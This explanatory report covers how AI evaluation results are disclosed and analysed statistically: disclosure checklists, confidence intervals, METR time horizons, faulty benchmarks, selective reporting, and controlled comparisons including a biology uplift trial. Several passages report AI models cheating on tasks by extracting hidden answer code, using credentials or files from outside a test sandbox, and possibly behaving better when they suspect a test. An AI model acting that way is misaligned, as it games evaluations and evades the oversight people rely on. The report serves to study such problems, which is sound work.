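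These counts also miss some tests of Chinese models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from a newsletter that translates Chinese writing on AI, describes tests by CAICT, a research institute linked to the Chinese government. In July 2025, CAICT published evaluations of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai), and rated nine of them medium risk. However, most of the results CAICT reports are anonymous, like those from the UK's institute.

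A full report doesn't prove that a system is safe. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the chemical and biological risk tests in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5. They include long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, troubleshooting of laboratory work, and virology. OpenAI ran the final round on the version it released, which not every developer does. This is good reporting, and OpenAI also decided to treat GPT-5 as having reached its High capability threshold in this area. OpenAI would score well for this card on a count of disclosures, even though the card describes a model that needs extra safeguards. Conversely, many small models with no safety report probably can't do much harm.

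Counts are most useful for finding specific gaps. If no company discloses the overlap between training data and test questions, readers have reason to be wary of capability scores in general, and regulators know which disclosure to ask for. An overall score or percentage is much less informative because it depends heavily on what the researchers chose to count.

### Applying a checklist to one result

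Researchers and officials have proposed several checklists for closing these gaps. Audit Cards cover the circumstances of an evaluation, such as who carried it out and what access they had. EvalCards, which are separate from Evaluation Cards, summarize a model's test results in a standard format. STREAM is a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. Developers who follow it explain, for example, how a test relates to a real threat and how human experts did on the same questions. In Reuel and colleagues' comparison, each of the three covers only part of what an evaluation report needs, and none stores the results of test runs.

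The Canadian AI Safety Institute's guidance is broader and applies to any evaluator. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by ISED, the government department that houses the institute, lists five things that evaluators should disclose at minimum. IBM's entry on risk evaluation in the Transparency Index is a good test of the list, because IBM got the highest score in the index's history and Wan and colleagues quote the entry as an example of a company giving its results directly. The entry consists of seven scores, from 0.81 for leaks of personal information to 0.87 for deception.

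| Item in the guidance | What IBM's entry gives | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Intent and context of use | Seven kinds of harm | Whether the test represents ordinary users or determined attackers |
| Methodology | The name of the test, ATTAQ, and the fact that a high score is good | What the score measures, the number of prompts, and who or what graded the answers |
| Model specifications | The name Granite-3.0-8B-Instruct | The settings, instructions and filters |
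| Caveats and uncertainty | Nothing | Confidence intervals and known sources of error |
| Conflicts of interest | The word "we", which suggests that IBM ran the test | An explicit statement of who ran it |

IBM's entry meets none of the five items in full. A reader can't tell whether the model is really worse at protecting personal information than at avoiding deception, because the gap between 0.81 and 0.87 could be due to chance if there were few prompts. The results are also for a Granite 3.0 model, while the index scored IBM on Granite 3.3, and safety can change between versions.

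This is one entry in a long report. IBM also got the point for publishing the code and prompts for its risk evaluation, so some of the missing details are probably available elsewhere, and most companies in the index published no risk results on release. But the example shows that a company can earn a point for publishing a risk evaluation even if readers can learn little from it. The Canadian questions are about whether someone could interpret the evaluation.

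Security doesn't explain these gaps. The guidance advises evaluators to withhold datasets that contain dangerous information, methods for breaking a model's safeguards, and some test questions that later models might otherwise train on. It suggests giving these to trusted bodies or the developer and publishing a general description instead. None of the information missing from IBM's entry is of this kind, and the number of prompts, the model's settings and the size of the error would be of little use to an attacker.

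Government testers have shown that this information can fit into a report. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in a 21-page document that describes the methods in appendices and states what the error bars in each chart mean (95% confidence intervals in one and standard errors in another). A bar showing one standard error is only about half as long as a 95% interval for the same data, so a reader who confused them would think some scores were much more precise than they are.

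Getting companies to fill in a checklist is harder than writing one. Reuel and colleagues point out that new forms duplicate work and that developers have not widely adopted such documentation in the past, so their tool fills in its fields automatically. This saves effort, but the tool cannot recover settings that nobody published. ISED also warns that rigid requirements could encourage gaming. The Transparency Index contains a mild sign of this, as almost all of IBM's answers follow the format of examples the team supplied. Copying a good example is harmless and probably what the team hoped for, but a company could also game the requirements by choosing an easy test and then filling in every field truthfully.

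## Test scores and their ranges

If IBM's scores of 0.81 and 0.87 are the shares of prompts that its model handled safely, the gap between them could easily arise by chance with 100 prompts per score, but would be very unlikely to with 1,000. A range around each score would have shown readers which case applied.

### How to calculate a range

Suppose a model answers 400 of 500 questions correctly, a score of 80%. Another 500 questions of the same kind would probably have given a slightly different score. The standard error is the typical size of such differences. Evan Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, set out how to calculate it for language models. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool. For questions marked right or wrong, the formula is:

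standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the score and n is the number of questions. In the example, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 80% plus or minus 3.5 points, or 76.5% to 83.5%. The 1.96 comes from the normal distribution (the bell curve), which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. The curve applies here because, by the central limit theorem, the average of many independent results approximately follows it.

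The width of the interval is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so halving it takes four times as many questions. This is expensive when an expert has to write each one.

The 95% means that if a tester repeated the whole exercise many times with fresh questions, about 95% of the resulting intervals would contain the true value. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) notes that people commonly misread it as a 95% probability that the true value lies in a particular interval. A Bayesian credible interval does have that meaning, but calculating one requires an assumption about which values were plausible before the test. If every accuracy from 0 to 100% was equally plausible, the credible interval for 400 correct answers out of 500 is 76.3% to 83.3%, which is close to the confidence interval. The misreading therefore does little harm on a test of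 this size, but it can do more when there are few data or good prior reasons to expect a particular result.

### Repeated runs and related questions

The formula assumes that every result is independent of the others. Tests of agents often break this assumption because testers run the same scenario many times. Suppose a tester runs 50 scenarios 20 times each, and the correlation between runs of the same scenario is 0.5. A correlation of 0 would mean that one run says nothing about the next, and 1 would mean that all 20 have the same outcome. The tester then has to divide the 1,000 runs by a correction called the design effect:

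1 + (20 − 1) × 0.5 = 10.5

The 1,000 runs give about as much information as 95 independent ones. For a score of 80%, this raises the margin of error from 2.5 points to 8, so the simple formula gives a range less than a third as wide as it should be.

Adding more runs of the same scenarios hardly helps. With 200 runs of each of the 50 scenarios, the tester would have 10,000 runs, equivalent to just under 100 independent ones. Keeping the total at 1,000 runs but using 100 scenarios with 10 runs each would give the equivalent of about 182. A report that gives only the total number of runs therefore leaves out the number of scenarios, which is more important.

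Repeated runs of the same task can have a correlation above 0.5. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded about half the time on the mixed tasks, the correlation between runs was about two-thirds. METR runs each task six times, and at that correlation six runs provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones.

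Different questions can also be related. Reading tests often have several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Miller corrected for this on real results from Anthropic's models:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Simple standard error | Corrected standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 |
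| MGSM (the same mathematics questions in several languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 |

Correcting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, so its 9,622 questions gave about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. The correction barely changed the error on RACE-H. Readers can't tell how large the correction will be from the number of questions alone, so Miller suggests that developers also publish the number of groups.

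Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature to reduce variation between runs, unless the tester wants to know how the model behaves at the lower temperature. In his example, a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 100%. Lowering the temperature so that the model always gives the same answer turns every chance above one half into certain success and every other chance into certain failure. This removes the variation between runs but triples the variation between questions, which running the test again can't reduce.

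### Small tests and zero failures

The normal approximation also needs a fairly large number of results. Bowyer and colleagues point out that many important tests for the most capable models are small because experts have to write and check the questions. One version of the AIME mathematics competition has 15 problems, and MLE Bench, which tests machine-learning engineering, has 75 tasks. FrontierMath had around 300 problems when they wrote, but some of its 23 categories had fewer than three, so a developer who reports scores by category is reporting the results of many small tests.

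One paper tested the usual formula by simulation. It generated 80,000 sets of imaginary test results with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions each, from models whose true accuracy was known, and counted how often each kind of interval contained that accuracy. With 100 questions, the standard 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time. The paper calls this kind of shortfall "fairly catastrophic", which seems too strong for the 100-question result, since making the interval about 10% wider would correct it. The shortfall was larger with fewer questions, however, and the formula fails completely when a model gets every question right or every question wrong, because it then gives an interval of zero width.

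An alternative from 1927, the Wilson interval, works much better. The usual formula takes the observed score as if it were the true one and computes a standard error from it. Wilson's method considers each possible true score in turn and keeps those under which the observed result would not be surprising. This table compares the two at the 95% level:

| Result | Usual formula | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
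| 20 correct of 20 | 100% to 100% | 83.9% to 100% |
| 19 correct of 20 | 85.4% to 104.6% | 76.4% to 99.1% |
| 41 correct of 50 | 71.4% to 92.6% | 69.2% to 90.2% |
| 400 correct of 500 | 76.5% to 83.5% | 76.3% to 83.3% |
| 0 failures in 300 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 1.3% |

With 500 questions, the choice of formula makes almost no difference. With 20, the usual formula can give a range that includes impossible scores above 100% or, if every answer is correct, a range of zero width, which would mean that 20 correct answers were enough to show that the model is perfect. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals for simple tests. For small tests with related questions, they favour Bayesian methods because Miller's correction for groups also gave intervals that were too narrow when data were limited.

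The last row of the table matters most for safety, because developers often want to show that a model never does something. Suppose a model produces no forbidden answers in 300 independent trials. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 4.9%. The tester can therefore rule out failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but not lower rates. Statisticians approximate this upper limit with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of trials. Wilson's upper limit is a little higher, at 1.3%, mainly because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% of the error on each side.

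A failure rate of 1% would mean 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. If 300 trials were 15 scenarios run 20 times each, and each scenario gave the same result every time, the tester would have only 15 independent results, and the true failure rate could be as high as 18%. "No failures observed" is therefore weak evidence unless the developer also reports the number of different scenarios.

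### Accuracy on which questions

NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. As ExecutiveGov summarises them, benchmark accuracy is performance on the fixed set of questions, while generalized accuracy is performance across a broader population of similar questions. This distinction addresses the objection that a model's score of 80% on a particular test has no uncertainty to report because nobody asked about any other questions.

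If a model always gives the same answers, a single run measures its benchmark accuracy exactly. Its generalized accuracy remains uncertain because the test contains only some of the possible questions. If answers vary from run to run, both are uncertain. On a 500-question test where a model's chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, Miller's formulas give a standard error after one run of 1.8 points for benchmark accuracy and 2.2 points for generalized accuracy. Ten runs reduce the first to 0.6 points but the second only to 1.4. After many runs, a developer can therefore publish a narrow interval that is correct for the benchmark but that readers may wrongly apply to the skill the benchmark is supposed to measure.

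Most readers want to know about the skill a test is meant to measure. A hospital cares about a model's score on 500 published medical questions only as a guide to how the model will do on the questions its own staff will ask. The NIST paper estimates generalized accuracy with regression models that also estimate how difficult each question is and where the variation in scores comes from. These estimates help identify odd questions, such as one that strong models fail and weak ones pass.

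Benchmark authors rarely draw questions at random, which is the weak point of both this approach and Miller's imaginary pool. They choose questions that are interesting, easy to mark or difficult for current models. The interval therefore applies to a population of questions chosen in the same way, which may not resemble what users ask, and no formula can correct for that.

### METR's time horizons

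METR's time horizons are a good example of how much uncertainty an interval can leave out. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. METR estimates it as follows:

1. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean. For some tasks it relies on an expert's estimate instead.
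2. It gives the model six attempts at each task, and human reviewers check any attempts that look like cheating.
3. It fits an S-shaped curve that relates the length of a task to the model's chance of success.
4. It reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

A horizon of two hours refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model can work alone. Models typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon also doesn't mean that the model can do any two-hour job, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic marking, and the human times are closer to those of a new contractor than of someone who already knows the project.

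METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR has few tasks long enough to show where a model this capable begins to fail, so small changes in the data can change the estimate a lot. It gave no precise estimate above 16 hours and called measurements in that range "unstable and less meaningful than at ranges with better task coverage", according to The Decoder.

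Adding long tasks to a test suite helps narrow the range around a score. METR first estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and said it did not think the top of the range reflected the model's real ability. In January, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This narrowed the ranges for recent models considerably.

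The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol show a problem that more tasks would not solve. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
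| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given |

The largest estimate is at least 24 times the smallest and far outside the interval around it. That interval covers only the error that remains after choosing how to score cheating. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

There are reasonable arguments for each rule. A customer who wants working software gets nothing from a model that cheats, which supports counting the attempts as failures. But the model might have been able to do the task honestly, so this rule may underestimate its ability. Leaving the attempts out avoids guessing, but it removed all the data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Counting the attempts as successes is the least useful rule for measuring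 software skill, though finding a flaw in a test environment is a skill that matters for security. Because METR published all three results, readers can see how much the choice mattered, whereas the first row alone would have looked fairly precise.

The shape of the curve is another source of error. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The correction affected older models less, because results become more sensitive to modelling choices as models approach the limits of the test. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, then rises steadily. Raising the horizon from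 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

METR also treats the human times as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the effect of dropping that assumption. Including the uncertainty in the human times made the intervals only 14% wider. Counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. This is a blog post with code written mostly by AI, so other researchers should check the exact figures before relying on them. But the small change in doubling time makes sense, since an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount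 leaves the growth rate unchanged. The post could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger people, which could affect the trend as well.

METR's trend is therefore probably more reliable than its figure for any one model. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons double roughly every 3.6 months. The new tasks should make the top of the scale more informative. But METR had to estimate how long they would take a person, and an interval that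 treats those estimates as exact would not reflect any errors in them.

### Faults in the test

A test score can also be wrong for reasons unrelated to sampling. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming test, has 500 problems, and a model gets credit for a problem if its code passes that problem's automatic checks. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions.

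The audit found faulty checks in about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole benchmark. The 95% interval for a score of 80% on 500 problems extends only 3.5 points each way, so the faulty checks could affect a score several times more than sampling error does. OpenAI audited problems that models tended to fail, so faulty checks are probably less common in the rest. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which would push their scores up but may not cancel out the effect of the faulty checks.

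Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, released a corrected version in June 2026 that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. A model's score on the old version is therefore not directly comparable with another model's score on the new one, even if both confidence intervals were calculated correctly.

Faulty questions distort comparisons between models less than they distort the scores. If a question's check rejects every correct solution, all the models lose the same point and their ranking may not change. Questions that have leaked into training data are worse for comparisons because they help some models more than others. Either fault could lead to the wrong decision about whether a model has reached a capability threshold.

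Independent auditors with private access to a test's questions could find faults in them, at some cost. In the meantime, a developer can more simply have experts read a random sample of a model's failures and report how many were caused by faults in the test.

### Choosing the best result

A good test can give a misleading score if a company runs it many times and publishes the best result. In the best-known dispute about this, in April 2025, Meta advertised a high ranking for Llama 4 on LMArena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The ranked model was a version adapted for conversation, not the one Meta released for download. Meta had labelled the ranked version experimental, but many readers thought the ranking applied to the model they could download. The released version ranked far lower when LMArena added it.

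Later that month, Shivalika Singh and colleagues argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that the problem went further. They identified 27 private variants that Meta had tested on LMArena before releasing Llama 4. LMArena disputed the criticism, arguing that a company that submits more models for testing is not treating its competitors unfairly. That may be true, but the highest of many scores is still usually too high.

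Suppose a company tests 27 equally good variants, each with a true accuracy of 80%, on different sets of 500 questions. On average, the best score will be about two standard errors above the true accuracy, or 83.6%. The usual 95% interval for that score is roughly 80.3% to 86.8%, which excludes the true value. The overestimate is smaller if all the variants answer the same questions, because an easy or hard set then raises or lowers all their scores together. In practice, some variants are better than others, so part of the top variant's lead may be real. The company can estimate how much by testing that variant again on new questions.

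LMArena already published confidence intervals, and Miller credits the site, under its earlier name of Chatbot Arena, with popularising them for AI models. The intervals did not protect against selection, because the formula doesn't account for results that a company doesn't publish. A reader needs to know how many versions and settings the developer tried, and whether it chose the one to report before or after seeing the scores.

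### How often developers report ranges

No published count seems to show how often system cards include intervals. Anka Reuel and colleagues checked more than 100,000 results for missing test settings, but their main findings do not include a count of intervals. In an earlier, narrower assessment published in 2024, Reuel and other researchers found that most of the 24 benchmarks they examined did not report the statistical significance of their results. In 2021 Benjamin Marie and colleagues reviewed 769 papers on machine translation and found that a growing number claimed an improvement from a difference in scores, without a significance test or human evaluation.

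Miller wrote in 2024 that results from ordinary question-and-answer tests lacked error bars. He named Meta's report on Llama 3 as an exception, but thought its intervals for reading tests were probably too narrow because Meta had not corrected for groups of related questions. This observation and the two counts are at least two years old, and practice may have improved. For example, METR and CAISI now routinely publish ranges.

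The advice to report a range with a test score is hardly controversial. CAISI's draft guidance on benchmarks recommends confidence intervals or standard errors and warns against generalising results beyond their intended scope, according to ExecutiveGov. Researchers face similar expectations when they submit papers. *HelpBench* (2026), a study of how well language models give privacy and security advice, includes an author checklist with questions about whether the paper has error bars, how they were calculated, and whether they show standard deviations or standard errors. With 400 correct answers out of 500, for example, the standard deviation of a single answer is 40 percentage points, while the standard error of the score is 1.8.

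Marketing is a more likely reason than cost for leaving out ranges. A claim to have the best score is less impressive if the chart shows that the lead could be due to chance. Cost is a poor excuse because a developer that has the individual results can calculate a simple interval in seconds, and Bowyer and colleagues provide free software for the harder cases. Repeating a long agent test is expensive, but a developer that can afford only one run has even more reason to publish a range.

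### How readers understand ranges

A developer might worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust its figures less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this general idea in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one with readers of the BBC News website. Participants read facts about subjects such as immigration and global warming. Some saw only a number, some saw a number with a range, and others were told in words that the number was uncertain.

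People in the experiments noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the numbers and the source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. This is good evidence that a numerical range does little harm to trust. A sentence such as "these results are subject to uncertainty" may be worse than a range, since it reduces trust in the developer somewhat and tells the reader almost nothing. The experiments did not test claims by AI companies about their own products, which readers may view with more suspicion. They also mainly measured trust, and readers can trust a range without understanding it.

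*At Home on the Range?* (2015), by Nathan Dieckmann, Ellen Peters and Robin Gregory, reported three studies of how likely people think different values within a range are. Participants' answers varied a great deal. People who were better with numbers were more likely to think that values near the middle were more probable than values at the ends. Including a best estimate with the range made this interpretation more common, and simple graphics reduced the disagreement between readers.

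For most test scores, values near the middle of the interval are more likely than values near its ends. In the example of 400 correct answers out of 500, the result is about seven times more probable if the true accuracy is 80% than if it is at either end of the interval. A critic who says that the accuracy could just as well be 76.5% is therefore exaggerating, and so is a company that says the same of 83.5%. The ends of the interval are not hard limits either, because a true value slightly outside them would fit the data almost as well as one slightly inside.

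Two models can be distinguishable even if their ranges overlap, though readers also tend to assume they aren't. Suppose one model gets 80% and another gets 85%, each on its own set of 500 questions. Their ranges overlap from 81.9% to 83.5%, but the 5-point gap is slightly more than chance would usually produce. When both models answer the same questions, a tester can compare them question by question and often detect even smaller differences.

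The best estimate is not always in the middle of its range. METR's usual method gave GPT-5.6 Sol a horizon of 11.3 hours, with an interval of 5 to 40 hours, whose midpoint is 22.5. If a newspaper printed only "5 to 40 hours", many readers would imagine a figure about twice as high as METR's.

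## Controlled comparisons

A test score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of virology questions that include images. Experts who took the test averaged 0.221, so the model did much better than they did, although 0.58 might look mediocre on its own.

A comparison is controlled when the two sides differ only in the thing being tested. The main kinds in AI reporting are one model against another, a model with and without its safeguards, and people with and without AI.

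### Two models on the same questions

Suppose one model gets 80% on a 500-question test and another gets 83%. If each answered its own set of 500 questions, the errors in the two scores are independent, and the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 500 + 0.83 × 0.17 / 500) = 2.5 percentage points

The 95% interval for the 3-point difference is −1.8 to 7.8 points. It includes zero, so chance could explain the lead.

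If both models answered the same 500 questions, they probably failed on many of the same hard ones, and the luck of an easy or hard set mostly cancels when a tester subtracts one score from the other. The formula for a paired comparison allows for this:

standard error = √(a² + b² − 2 × r × a × b)

Here a and b are the standard errors of the two scores, and r is the correlation between the models' results. With a correlation of 0.7, the standard error of the difference falls to 1.3 points and the margin of error to 2.6. The interval now runs from 0.4 to 5.6 points. Because it excludes zero, the paired analysis detects a difference between the models that the unpaired analysis of the same scores did not.

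A correlation of 0.7 corresponds to roughly these counts:

| | Second model right | Second model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First model right | 385 | 15 |
| First model wrong | 30 | 70 |

The 455 questions on which the models agree don't show which is better. The comparison depends on the other 45, of which the second model won 30. If the models were equally good, each of those 45 would be like a coin toss, and a split at least this uneven would happen about 3.6% of the time.

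Without pairing, a tester would need more than 1,600 questions per model to get the same precision. Pairing requires no extra testing if the tester kept the individual answers. Outsiders can't pair the results from the two published scores, because 80% and 83% are compatible with many different tables. A developer could solve this by publishing the four counts.

Companies sometimes publish only part of such a table. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) relays an unnamed security firm's claim that every other frontier model it tested had missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos 5.2 found. This is like reporting the 30 without the 15, since Mythos might have missed just as many bugs that the other models found.

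### Developers' own comparison tables

Anthropic's main cybersecurity comparison for Mythos 5.2 is more informative. The model rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published software vulnerabilities, compared with 81.3% for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off. Help Net Security calls this a relative increase of 10.2%. It is also a lead of 8.3 percentage points, or a 44% reduction in the share of vulnerabilities missed. All three figures are correct, so readers need the two raw scores to interpret them.

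With this many vulnerabilities, the margin of error on the difference is only about 2.3 points, even without pairing. The lead is therefore very unlikely to be chance, unless many of the vulnerabilities are closely related. However, the lead might not all reflect skill, because the vulnerabilities were already public and the newer model's training data may have covered more of them.

The benchmark table on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page is harder to interpret. It has no ranges, and some rows are not like-for-like:

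- On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.2 has 76.3% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber has 61%. A footnote explains that each laboratory's scores are based on different tasks, so the 15-point gap could come from the tasks.
- On FrontierCode 2.0, a programming test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ran at medium effort and Fable 5.2 at a much higher setting.
- On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work, Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2% on a marking rubric but loses by 1785 to 1800 on Elo, a rating based on head-to-head contests.

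Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing these differences and for including in the table a test that Fable 5.2 lost to Gemini. But many readers will look at the numbers and skip the footnotes.

A change of harness can also reverse a ranking. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test to support the settings of newer models. Opus 5 led Mythos 5 by 0.59 to 0.56 on the old version and trailed it by 0.55 to 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic doesn't consider these differences meaningful, which seems right, but a reader who saw only one version's scores could have concluded that one model was better.

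A comparison of behaviour can be unfair even when every model gets the same tasks. Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, and a model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the environment in 3.1% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.1 in 21%. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 could easily be due to chance, but the improvement over Mythos 5.1 is far too large for that. However, Mythos 5.2 also said more often than any other recent Claude model that it suspected a test. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the model behaving better because it thought it was being observed, and no statistical method can correct for this after the test.

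### With and without safeguards

Developers use two kinds of safeguard, which need different tests. Filters sit outside the model, so a tester can switch them off without changing the weights. Refusals come from training, so testing the model without them requires a differently trained version, which developers call "helpful-only".

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again differ only in their filters, so any gap between their scores should come from the filters or chance. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific work, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos scored 75.3%. The 0.7-point gap is less than one task in a hundred, so the filters seem to hinder legitimate users very little on these tasks.

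This comparison doesn't measure how much protection the filters give, because that would require testing on dangerous tasks. Anthropic reports only Mythos's scores on the cybersecurity and protein-design tests. Adding Fable's scores would show how much ability the filters remove, at least for users who don't try to bypass them.

Fable also falls back on an older model when its filters block a request, using Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. A score for Fable can therefore partly measure another model. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that several organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some also withheld their private questions because Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts for 30 days. Anyone who publishes a score for such a system should state what share of the answers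 came from the fallback model.

Comparisons between two sets of filters can also mislead. In early testing, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and it says the new safeguards are as robust. That may be true, but blocks would also fall if the filters let more harmful requests through. Running the same harmless and harmful requests through both sets of filters would distinguish the two explanations.

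Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for its expert exercises and some automated tests, because refusals would have lowered the scores. Experts found that this version rarely had new ideas and was overconfident about its plans. Anthropic saw some of the same faults in the final model but acknowledges that they may be worse in the helpful-only version. It cites these weaknesses in arguing that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace scarce weapons experts, so the tests may have made the released model look somewhat less capable than it is.

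### Novices in a laboratory

Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Measuring it requires a control group that does the same task without the system. Organisers should assign people to the groups at random, because those who choose to use AI may differ in skill or motivation from those who don't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Earlier hands-on studies were short or had at most ten participants. This one had 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in four-hour sessions on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and carried a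 gene for a fluorescent protein.

Seventy-seven people, chosen at random, had access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet. The other 76 had only the internet, and the organisers blocked AI tools on their devices. The models had no safety classifiers. Participants received no protocol and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

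The main outcome, which the researchers registered in advance, was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

| Outcome | With AI | Internet only | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Growing cells, regular attenders only | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

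The P-value in the first row means that if AI made no difference, a result at least this favourable to AI would occur about 76% of the time. The P-value in the last row is below 0.05, the usual cut-off for significance. But the researchers tested several tasks in two ways, so one such result could easily occur by chance.

AI users did get further on average, and they were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because nobody can reach a late step in a task without passing the earlier ones. AI users also grew cells about six days sooner.

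Participants' experience suggests why the benefit was small. Models often gave wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and novices couldn't easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them. During the trial, AI users became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the other group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

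### What the null result means

This trial is too imprecise to support a headline that AI does not help novices make viruses. The completion rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, but the 95% interval for that ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI users being anywhere from about a quarter as likely to finish as non-users to more than two and a half times as likely.

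The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but fewer people finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that, at the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, roughly a rise from 6.6% to 12%.

They therefore combined the results of all five tasks in a Bayesian model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper limit matches the one above by coincidence.) The estimated probability of some benefit was 85.5%. The researchers devised this post-hoc analysis after seeing how few people had finished. They had good reason to, but a post-hoc estimate deserves less weight than a planned one because researchers can choose among many reasonable models.

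Mid-2025 models probably gave novices a modest advantage. A very large one is unlikely, but a doubling is still possible. This isn't very reassuring if even a small increase in the number of capable attackers would be dangerous.

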